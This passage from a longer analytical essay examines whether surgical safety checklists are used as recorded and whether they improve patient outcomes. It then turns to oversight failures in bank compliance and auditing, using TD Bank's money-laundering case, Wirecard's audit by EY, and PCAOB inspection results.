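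## Do hospitals use their surgical checklists as recorded, and do patients fare better?

Outsiders can check on a surgical team far more easily than on officers choosing targets. To study the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008, researchers have watched and filmed operations, compared what they saw with the hospital's paperwork, and followed patients for weeks afterwards. They have found that completed forms are a poor guide to what teams do. But there is good evidence that patients have fewer complications when a hospital introduces the checklist with care, whereas no one has shown a similar benefit from the review of airstrikes.

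### Three pauses in an operation

The original checklist has 19 items, and the team goes through them aloud at three points. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) set out the items in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*:

- **Sign in**, before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, consent, procedure and the site of the operation. They check that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also go over allergies, the airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
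- **Time out**, before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role. The team confirms the patient, site and procedure again, talks through what might go wrong, and checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the theatre. A nurse confirms the name of the procedure, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, the labels on any specimens, and any problems with equipment. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss the patient's recovery.

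Some of these items could stop an operation on the wrong patient. Others, such as the introductions, are meant to get people talking. The designers wanted better communication as well as fewer omissions, so saying the items aloud is part of the intervention. A nurse who silently reads the notes and ticks "allergies" has done the check without informing the surgeon.

### What observers saw

Brown, Bermingham and colleagues reported in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021) that the paperwork at a hospital in Adelaide showed 100% compliance with the checklist, but auditors who watched found 3.5%.

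Adelaide is an extreme case, but other researchers have found wide gaps too. Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017), in *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, sent trained observers into 11 hospitals and audited the medical records. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, reviewed video of 45 operations in a gynaecological theatre in Copenhagen. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, used video to review only the time out in 212 blood-vessel procedures in Belgium. A hybrid operating room has built-in imaging equipment.

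| Study | Items completed, according to records | Items completed, according to observers |
|---|---|---|
| Giles and colleagues | 86% | 27% |
| Møller and colleagues | 89% | 47% |
| Rennie and colleagues | 95.5% | 46.8% |

These are average shares of checklist items, so 47% means that a typical team covered about half the list, not that half the teams skipped it. In the Copenhagen theatre, every team did some kind of sign in and time out, and 80% did a sign out.

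Møller and colleagues credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage, so a nurse who checked the pulse oximeter without speaking got no credit. On video, one of 45 teams mentioned the oximeter check, while the records showed it ticked for 36. The researchers noted that teams had in fact done this check. Teams also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to qualify. Only 15 of the 36 sign outs therefore got credit for the count. The time limit has some justification, since an early count can't account for a sponge that someone leaves behind later.

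According to the records, team members introduced themselves in 43 of 45 operations, but the video showed introductions in three. This gap is harder to excuse because introductions must be spoken, although some staff may have introduced themselves earlier in the day or worked together for years. Staff mentioned antibiotics during sign-in in five operations, compared with 31 in the records. The study did not establish whether the other patients received the drugs.

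The records also omitted some checks that teams had done. Every team confirmed the patient's identity at sign in, but the records showed this for only 39 of the 45. Giles and colleagues likewise saw teams confirm the patient in 99% of operations and the procedure in 97%, even though overall completion was only 27%. Teams seem to do the checks that guard against the most notorious mistakes and skip many of the others.

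### How the definition changes the answer

The same operations can produce very different compliance rates, depending on what is counted. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports observations of 294 operations at five British hospitals. Teams attempted a time out in 87% of operations, with rates ranging from 42% to 100% across the hospitals. They communicated all the required information in 141 operations, or 48%, and attempted a sign out in only 9%. A hospital could accurately present any of these figures as "checklist compliance" in its annual report.

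An all-or-nothing rule is stricter still. A team that remembered each of the 19 items 84% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole list in fewer than 4% of operations. A figure like Adelaide's 3.5% therefore doesn't by itself show that staff ignored the checklist.

Definitions can't explain the whole gap, however. If staff filled in the forms to a looser standard than the observers used, the forms should still have more ticks where teams had done more. Researchers in a network of nine Spanish hospitals tested this by watching 85 operations and comparing each item with the form. Agreement was barely better than chance for every item (kappa below 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa can also be low when staff tick nearly everything, but a form filled in that way can't be used to distinguish careful teams from careless ones anyway.

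The Spanish researchers also examined the records of 280 earlier operations. Of these, 83% included the checklist, but only 28% had one that was completely filled in. Hospitals with electronic forms had higher recorded compliance and lower actual compliance. One likely reason is that software can block nurses from doing anything else until the form is complete. In some Australian hospitals, staff can't open the case notes until they have filled in the checklist, so busy nurses complete it before the team has talked through the checks, often well before the patient enters the room.

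In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) point to another weakness of routine audits. The person who reports compliance belongs to the team being audited and may be under pressure to report good results. In Copenhagen, one nurse ticks every box, including those that depend on the surgeon and the anaesthetist, and would need courage to record that the surgeon had refused to stop and listen.

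In the Spanish study, the odds of actual compliance were nearly 13 times as high when the surgeon had a positive attitude to the checklist. Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start a time out or to complete it thoroughly. Perhaps they have seen so many routine cases that the pause feels unnecessary, or fewer colleagues dare to remind them.

### Do teams behave better when someone is watching?

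People tend to behave better when they are watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect, so the observed rates are more likely to be too high than too low. If teams covered 47% of the items when they knew about the cameras, they probably didn't cover more without them.

Cameras may reduce the effect. The Copenhagen theatre used the OR Black Box, which records video, sound and equipment data. Staff had consented to it, and it had been running for nearly a year, so Møller and colleagues thought the staff had probably got used to it. Turley and Brindle make the same argument for the Belgian study, and add that several raters can watch the same recording, which they can't do with a live operation.

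The company behind the OR Black Box has an interest in showing that paperwork is unreliable, and the Danish researchers rated their videos at its offices in Toronto. But Giles and colleagues used observers in the room and found an even wider gap between the records and actual checklist use, so the discrepancy isn't limited to studies that used the cameras.

The effect of observation may even be useful in a working hospital, as opposed to a study. The checklist itself requires team members to say things aloud and listen to one another, so somebody is always observing them. After finding that checklist use was 3.5%, the Adelaide hospital went through five rounds of changing the process and measuring again, which raised use to 63%, according to Brown and colleagues. The hospital's own records already showed 100% use, so they would not have revealed the problem.

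### Did patients have fewer complications?

Three large studies have dominated the argument about patients. They used different designs and reached different answers.

Haynes and colleagues ran the WHO's own study in 2007 and 2008 at eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. A full-time data collector at each hospital recorded complications and deaths in hospital for up to 30 days after surgery. The local investigators then learned where their hospital's practice was weak and introduced the checklist with lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the collectors recorded the same outcomes again. The study compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it.

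In Norway, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals worked without the checklist for three months, then adopted it one at a time, a few weeks apart, in an order the researchers drew at random. The researchers could compare each specialty before and after it adopted the checklist, and the specialties still waiting helped show whether complications were falling anyway. Staff knew whether they were using the checklist but not which outcomes the researchers were measuring.

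The main reason for doubt is the Ontario study by David Urbach and colleagues (2014). It covered about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before adoption with the three months after. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), a review of 25 studies, reports the Ontario results.

| | Complications, without and with checklist | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) | Deaths, without and with checklist | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
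|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, Haynes and colleagues | 11.0%, 7.0% | 4.0 (about 2.7 to 5.3) | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.7 (about 0.2 to 1.2) |
| Norway, Haugen and colleagues | 19.9%, 12.4% | 7.5 (5.5 to 9.5) | 1.6%, 1.0% | 0.5 (−0.2 to 1.3) |
| Ontario, Urbach and colleagues | 3.86%, 3.82% | 0.04 (about −0.12 to 0.20) | 0.71%, 0.65% | 0.06 (about −0.01 to 0.13) |

The intervals marked "about" are simple calculations from the published rates. They ignore differences between hospitals, and for Ontario they assume equal numbers of operations before and after. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

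Haugen and colleagues' best-known result is a fall in complications from 19.9% to 11.5%, or 8.4 percentage points (95% interval 6.3 to 10.5). The 11.5% rate covers only the 2,263 operations in which staff recorded all three parts of the checklist. In another 820 operations after the checklist arrived, they recorded only some of it or none. Leaving those out could overstate the benefit, because a team may skip the checklist when a patient is in serious trouble. The table therefore uses the rate for all 3,083 operations.

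The two rates imply that about 15% of the patients in the 820 operations had complications. Partial use may have helped a little and full use more, or the patients in those operations may have been sicker to begin with.

The mix of operations also changed during the trial. Orthopaedic surgery, which had a much lower complication rate than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of the fully checked ones. After adjusting for specialty, age, illness, urgency and type of anaesthetic, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were 1.95 times as high without the checklist (95% interval 1.59 to 2.40). However, the checklist group in this calculation includes only fully checked operations. The paper corrects for skipped checklists in a separate analysis, which doesn't adjust for the mix of patients.

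The trial covered only five specialties. Patients within each one may resemble one another, and the researchers did not calculate how much, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers also relied on nurses' own records of when the checklist was used, and video has since contradicted such records elsewhere. If teams used the checklist less than the nurses recorded, the benefit of proper use could be larger than the trial found, or something else could have caused part of the improvement.

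Even so, a fall of more than a third in complications would be hard to explain by these weaknesses alone. The effect also remained after the researchers adjusted for changes over time within each specialty, with an odds ratio of 1.84 (1.27 to 2.65). If the overall figure is roughly right, using the checklist in 13 operations prevents a complication in one patient.

### Why do the studies disagree?

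Deaths after surgery are rare, so small studies can easily miss a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6% to 1.2%, a trial would need roughly 14,000 patients in each group. The Norwegian trial had about 2,000. Its death rate fell by over a third, not far from the fall in the WHO study, but chance could easily have produced that. The trial shouldn't be counted as evidence that the checklist doesn't save lives.

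The Ontario study had plenty of patients, and its confidence intervals rule out relative falls of more than about 5% in complications and about 18% in deaths. The WHO study had found falls of 36% in complications and nearly half in deaths. So the Ontario hospitals, taken together, got far less benefit than the WHO study had led people to expect.

The Ontario and WHO studies both compare periods before and after the checklist, so other changes between those periods could have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues kept the WHO study under a year to limit this, and the fall in complications remained significant whichever hospital they left out. But the eight hospitals had volunteered for a WHO project and had a local leader and managers who supported it, so they may have been about to improve anyway.

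Staff also knew they were part of a study. Data collectors watched 37.5% of the operations directly, and their presence made no difference to the significance of the results. That is good evidence against teams behaving well only when an observer was in the room, but it can't rule out that knowing about the study changed how all the teams behaved.

Recorded complication rates before the checklist also differed, from 3.9% in Ontario to 11% in the WHO study and 19.9% in Norway. Ontario included all kinds of surgery, so less serious operations may explain some of the difference. Ontario may also have recorded a smaller share of its complications, in which case its data could have missed some of the improvement.

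**Poor use.** Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 98% of operations. Critics of the study, as summarised by Møller and colleagues, objected that the figure was self-reported, that most hospitals had adopted the list unchanged on the health ministry's orders, and that staff had received written material but no formal training. Given the comparisons of records with video, a self-reported 98% can't be taken at face value.

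A New Zealand study supports the critics. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at one of the WHO study's original hospitals and 100 at a similar hospital nearby that had adopted the checklist on its own. The WHO study hospital did the time out in 99% of operations and the other did it in 48%. For the sign in, the figures were 96% and 31%. A benefit measured at the first hospital might well not appear at the second.

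The neighbouring hospital did better at involving the team. Its surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the leading of the checklist, and more of them took part in it. At the WHO hospital, nurses led every stage. If the team's conversation matters more than the checklist items, the WHO hospital's near-perfect figure could overstate how well it used the checklist.

Supporters of checklists can blame any disappointing result on poor use, so use needs the same scrutiny when the result is good. In the WHO study, teams carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients after the checklist arrived, up from 34%, yet nobody concluded that the study was invalid. The Ontario result is still useful to a health minister, because it shows that ordering every hospital to adopt a checklist, with modest support, produced little measurable change within three months.

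The WHO study's hospitals provide mixed evidence on whether checklists work by improving teamwork or by getting staff to carry out the steps themselves. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of infection at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist there probably worked by getting staff to do something already known to prevent infections. Three hospitals in the study had to start giving antibiotics in the operating theatre instead of on the wards, where delays were common.

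At another hospital, teams were already taking all six measured steps for 94% of patients, and that rate didn't change. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The drop might be due to the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, to chance, or to an improvement already under way. Data from one hospital aren't enough to tell which.

The case for teamwork is weaker than its popularity suggests, and teaching it evidently doesn't guarantee safer surgery. The Norwegian researchers expected the checklist to improve safety culture, but a parallel study found that it didn't, although staff felt better able to handle complex situations. De Jager and colleagues also include two British studies from 2015 that trained surgical teams in teamwork. In one, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% but fell slightly in a comparison group. In the other, they rose from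 14% to 18%, which could have been chance.

A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time has less to gain from a reminder. In the WHO study, the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, and from 0.9% to 0.6% in those in richer countries, where the change was not statistically significant. In a trial in India of 700 patients having operations on the digestive system, 5.7% died with the checklist and 10% without it, although the overall rate of complications did not fall significantly.

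### What the reviews add

de Jager and colleagues found that complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 studies and rose in one. Only four of all 25 studies had a comparison group at the same time, and many combined the checklist with team training. The reviewers suspected that other changes in hospitals, and journals' preference for positive results, might explain many of the improvements. They declined to combine the studies into a single estimate, which seems right given how much they differed.

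Counting significant results can mislead, because a study too small to detect a real effect counts the same as a large one that found none. The review also concluded that no study in a developed country had found a significant fall in deaths, but its own table includes a Dutch study of 25,513 patients in which the odds of death fell by 15% after adjustment for differences between patients (95% interval 2% to 27%). The reviewers seem to have used the unadjusted rates.

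Later evidence from rich countries is more favourable to the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review from October 2024, includes a Scottish study of more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. Before the checklist, the death rate after surgery was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while Scotland was introducing the checklist, and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Overall, the researchers associated the checklist with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths.

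Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so it is unlikely that Scottish hospitals were just getting better at everything. The comparison is less useful for isolating the checklist's effect, because Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that programme may also have helped surgical patients. Still, a long trend with a comparison group is much better evidence than two three-month periods. Scotland and Ontario both introduced the checklist across a whole health system, so their results may differ because of how they introduced it and how long the researchers waited.

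The checklist probably reduces complications when a hospital trains its staff, adapts the list and has senior people who want it to work. Its effect on deaths is less certain, and probably smaller in hospitals that were already good. The largest estimated benefits come from hospitals with strong support or plenty of room to improve, so other hospitals are likely to benefit less.

Researchers still lack good evidence linking how teams use the checklist to how patients fare. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), another systematic review, notes that after more than a decade there was little research on how teams complete the checklist and how this relates to its effectiveness. Møller and colleagues had both video and outcomes, but only eight of their 45 patients returned to hospital within 30 days, far too few to show whether the fuller checklists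 had helped. A study that filmed several thousand operations could compare outcomes for patients whose teams discussed the whole checklist with outcomes for those whose teams only ticked the boxes.

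## What did bank compliance systems and auditors miss?

Unlike a hospital, which usually knows when a patient dies, a bank may never learn that a criminal has used it. Nobody has a reliable count of the laundered money that passes through banks, so researchers can't compare results with and without compliance checks, as they did for surgical teams. Most public knowledge of what banks missed comes from prosecutions, in which investigators read years of internal reports and messages.

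One of the most detailed cases is TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States and part of Canada's Toronto-Dominion group. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, and it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true.

### Three lines of control

Banks usually describe their internal controls as three lines, a scheme popular with the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body:

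- **Business units**, such as branches, take on customers and are responsible for the risks those customers bring.
- **Compliance and risk staff** write the rules, monitor transactions and challenge the business units.
- **Internal audit** tests the work of both and reports to the board's audit committee, so that it doesn't depend on the managers it examines.

Regulators and external auditors are outside these lines. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires much of this structure, including a responsible officer and independent testing.

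Transaction monitoring belongs to the compliance staff. In a large bank it should work like this:

1. Software compares transactions with a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. A rule might look for customers who send more than $9,000 by wire within five days.
2. A match generates an alert.
3. An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the activity is suspicious.
4. If it is, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

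Branch staff can also report odd behaviour directly to compliance, including things software can't detect, such as a stranger depositing cash into somebody else's account. For cash transactions above $10,000, the bank must file a separate report that names the person at the counter.

Filing a report doesn't by itself stop a payment or close an account. Much of the system therefore serves to inform the police, and it works as a safeguard only if the bank also acts on what it finds.

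### What TD Bank left unmonitored

After about 2011, TD's software did not screen domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house, most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, or many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went through without automated monitoring. These were 92% of transactions by number, the figure prosecutors emphasised, and 74% by value.

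On these figures, the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. A bank with limited staff has good reason to focus on larger payments, and many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk. But TD had not systematically reviewed its monitoring exclusions since 2008. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic electronic transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start monitoring them.

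TD also hardly changed its rules for the remaining transactions. It added no rules from 2014 to late 2022, and it removed at least nine over the longer period that prosecutors examined.

In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, but it screened no Zelle payments until March 2020. That August it began applying two rules designed for wire transfers, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so they would have had to send nearly all of that within five days to set off an alert. In July 2021 compliance executives told the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that TD had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was literally true, although the rules had almost no chance of catching anything.

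Three networks took advantage of the bank:

| Network | Period | Money moved through TD | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Ying Sze and associates | January 2018 to February 2021 | about $474 million | Cash deposits into other people's accounts, then bank cheques and wires |
| Shell companies posing as jewellery dealers | March 2021 to March 2023 | about $123 million | Cash deposits, then transfers between TD accounts |
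| A network using cash machines in Colombia | November 2019 to November 2022 | over $39 million | Wires into TD accounts, then withdrawals with dozens of debit cards |

These amounts add up to less than the $671 million total that TD admitted, probably because corrupt employees also opened accounts for other launderers using the Colombian method.

The 92% figure explains little about the largest scheme, since Sze brought cash to the counter. A more relevant gap opened in 2011, when TD switched off a set of rules for large cash deposits by businesses in order to recalibrate them. It did not restore them until late 2022. The jewellery network deposited more than $122 million in its main account without triggering any automated alerts. One of the disabled rules would have produced about 161 alerts on that account and another 271 on business accounts that Sze's network controlled.

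That calculation is a useful test because it applies the missing check to the real transactions. But it can't show that analysts would have acted on the alerts, and they already had plenty of warnings about Sze.

### Who knew, and why nothing changed

On 21 July 2020 Sze carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown New York, while the account's owner sat in the background, and another for $290,000 at a second branch. When a branch employee asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is". One manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". A third manager appealed to regional managers, writing that the tellers no longer felt comfortable.

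Some branch staff reported Sze to compliance, but many transactions went unreported. Sze had given employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank also failed to name Sze as the person making the transaction in 564 cash reports covering about $413 million. Its software prefilled the account holder's details, so staff could complete and submit the form without recording who made the transaction.

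The warnings that reached compliance went to an understaffed team that processed them by hand. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches to stop reporting customers the team already knew about, unless their activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. An overloaded team might sensibly want fewer duplicate reports, but several branch employees concluded that the bank had looked at the activity and was comfortable with it.

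The officer in charge of the US anti-money-laundering programme regularly received figures that showed Sze's companies as extreme outliers. According to the February 2020 report, two of them had bought $8.5 million in bank cheques, almost entirely with cash. Nobody else received these reports, but the officer assumed that other executives did and so did not read them carefully.

Compliance staff spotted the Colombian scheme much earlier. In April 2019 a new team analysed 74 accounts, and its recommendations included that TD look for "inside jobs". Senior executives had seen versions of the analysis by September, but over the next 18 months the bank adopted none of the recommendations. It abandoned changes to branch policy because they would have required more staff and might have harmed the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to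 $151.8 million in 2021. Five employees had been helping launderers, often for bribes, and TD identified none of them until police arrested the first in October 2023.

Internal audit, the third line, reported in 2018 that the monitoring rules relied on an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020 it reported that the bank had no procedure for introducing new rules, essentially the same problem the OCC had found in 2013. The 2020 findings were still unresolved a year later. Three sets of outside consultants also identified weaknesses, and the bank's boards heard about the audit findings and the plans to fix them.

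The regulators had more power than the auditors and had already used it against TD. The OCC and FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 over its failure to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. In 2015 the OCC told TD to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Executives put the work on hold in 2016 for lack of resources and again in 2017, partly because of cost. Compliance leaders still told OCC examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new monitoring rules were in development, but TD never introduced them.

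Prosecutors traced much of this to what executives called the "flat cost paradigm", under which departmental budgets were not supposed to grow. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits grew by about 26%. In 2019 the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer acknowledged a "historical underspend" in an email, but took credit in self-assessments for staying within the flat budget.

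The budget also weakened the bank's checks on its own rules. A bank can test a threshold by examining transactions just below it for suspicious ones that the rule missed. After the authorities penalised another bank in 2018 for stopping such tests, the officer in charge of TD's US programme assured an internal committee that TD tested every rule, but between 2018 and 2022 it tested one of about 40 rules.

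People on all three lines had found important parts of the problem, so a lack of information was not the main failure. The remedies required spending or restrictions on profitable customers, and they could not impose either. Similarly, the aid official who objected to the Yabisat airstrike could not stop it. Even when TD decided to close an account for suspicious activity, the closure took nearly four months on average, and customers moved another $5.16 billion through such accounts in the meantime.

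The statement of facts is a negotiated document that supports a conviction, and the executives it describes were not parties to the agreement. Hindsight also makes the warnings it describes look more obvious, as with the note about the Minab school. But TD had little reason to admit damaging claims that it could disprove.

The case also offers some evidence that compliance can work. Sze had tried numerous institutions and found TD by far the most permissive. TD managers noted in 2019 that other banks' safeguards were shutting out the Colombian launderers, who were moving to TD. Those safeguards protected the other banks, though they may have diverted the laundering more than they reduced it.

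### Repairs since the plea

To settle the criminal case, TD agreed to pay nearly $1.9 billion and retain an independent compliance monitor for three years, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Other regulators' penalties brought the total above $3 billion. Prosecutors gave the bank only partial credit for cooperation because it failed to pass on relevant concerns promptly during the investigation.

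The bank also recovered some bonuses from its chief executive and others, which reduced its fine by about $2 million (Argentieri, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*). That is about 0.1% of the criminal penalty. In July 2026, two former mid-level employees received prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through TD accounts (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*).

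TD's US repairs will continue into 2027, and the monitor's three-year term would normally last until at least late that year. On 3 December 2026, TD's chief executive, Raymond Chun, said he was confident that the bank would complete its planned actions in 2026 and that it was focusing more on validating them. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reports that the bank spent $561 million on the US repairs that year and expects to spend another $350 million to $400 million the following year. TD also plans to open 100 new US branches by the end of 2028, if regulators approve.

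The spending is a clear change from the flat budgets, and TD's US head said the programme was in "a much stronger place" than a year earlier. But TD also told its regulator for three years that new rules were coming. Better evidence would be the share of transactions it now screens and the results of the threshold tests it once neglected, preferably reported by the monitor.

### How common are such failures?

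Other recent cases resemble TD's. In October 2026 Bank of America admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and US authorities imposed penalties of more than $1.21 billion. The bank had failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026). The OCC (2024) had already issued an order against the bank, partly for failing to correct a known deficiency in its customer checks.

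Internal audit seems to have failed differently at Bank of America than at TD. TD's internal audit found serious problems that managers left unresolved. Bank of America's missed longstanding problems, according to the Treasury findings reported in Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. Bank of America also relied heavily on police inquiries and tips from other banks to find suspicious activity. It said it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" with its repairs.

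The brokerage UBS Financial Services promised in a 2018 settlement to improve its monitoring of foreign currency transactions. FinCEN concluded in 2026 that the firm had not made the changes, according to Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. Regulators also fined American Express $350 million for allegedly failing to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*.

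These cases show how a compliance programme that looked adequate on paper can fail for years, but they are not enough to estimate what share of the more than 4,000 banks in the United States has such a programme. The cases are public because regulators found something wrong, so they leave out banks whose checks work and banks whose failures nobody has discovered.

The number of cases also depends on how hard regulators look. Enforcement against auditors fell sharply in 2025, according to Accounting Today, but that alone is no reason to think auditors improved. To estimate a rate for banks, a regulator would have to examine a random sample of them as thoroughly as prosecutors examined TD.

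### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Outside auditors give investors a separate opinion on whether a company's accounts are reliable. For about a decade, the accounting firm EY gave clean opinions on the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard supposedly held in the Philippines. The two banks named in the paperwork said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents were false. Wirecard then said the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

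The Financial Times had published doubts about Wirecard for years. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. After Wirecard collapsed, the newspaper reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of obtaining confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums.

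EY blamed an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. Fraudsters can fool a careful auditor, but asking the bank directly is a standard way to avoid relying on the client's paperwork. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. EY's refusal in 2020 exposed the fraud only after investors and lenders had relied on its earlier opinions.

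### How often do auditors lack evidence?

Outsiders can see regular failure rates for audits, but not for bank compliance. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects accounting firms and publishes the share of audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found such deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

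| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| All six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*), so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Of 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025, only one led the company to correct its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The center represents the audit industry, but its point is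 fair, because most companies' accounts would presumably be roughly right even if the auditor did a poor job.

For the same reason, a low number of corrections is weak evidence that audits catch errors. A company corrects its accounts only after somebody discovers the mistake, and Wirecard's false figures went uncorrected for years.

The sudden improvement is harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Accounting firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the dates on the four firms' final reports spanned nine weeks, whereas all four reports had the same date a year earlier.

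The drop in audit deficiencies is unlikely to be due to chance. The published rates imply deficiencies in about 20 of 256 Big Four audits in 2025, down from about 50 of 255 in 2024. According to the post, the probability of a drop that large from random variation is 1 in 14,000, though this assumes that inspectors chose audits the same way in both years.

Its argument from the trend is weaker because it starts in 2022, when the Big Four's rate was 26%, which makes 8% look extraordinary. The rate had been 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Figures for smaller US firms, published after the post, also show large falls. This is evidence against the regulator having favored the Big Four, but not against it having become more lenient with every firm. Abroad, regulators found more problems in a 2025 survey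 covering 52 jurisdictions, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

EY credits its improvement, from 28% to 5%, to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the regulator was still trying to identify what had produced the results. Better audits and softer inspections could both have contributed. The PCAOB could test whether its own standard had changed by having a second team re-inspect some of the audits without knowing the first team's findings.

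### Who pays the auditor?

A listed company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who objects to the accounts may lose the client, and perhaps other business, while the investors who would benefit have no direct say in the contract. Auditors also have some reason to object, because investors can sue them, and Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal. But a manager's threat to change auditors is more immediate, because lawsuits usually come years later.

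After Enron, Congress tried to weaken managers' influence over auditors, although companies still pay for their own audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the power to hire auditors to a committee of independent directors, restricted the consulting work that auditors can sell to their clients, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Some of the best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned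 more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

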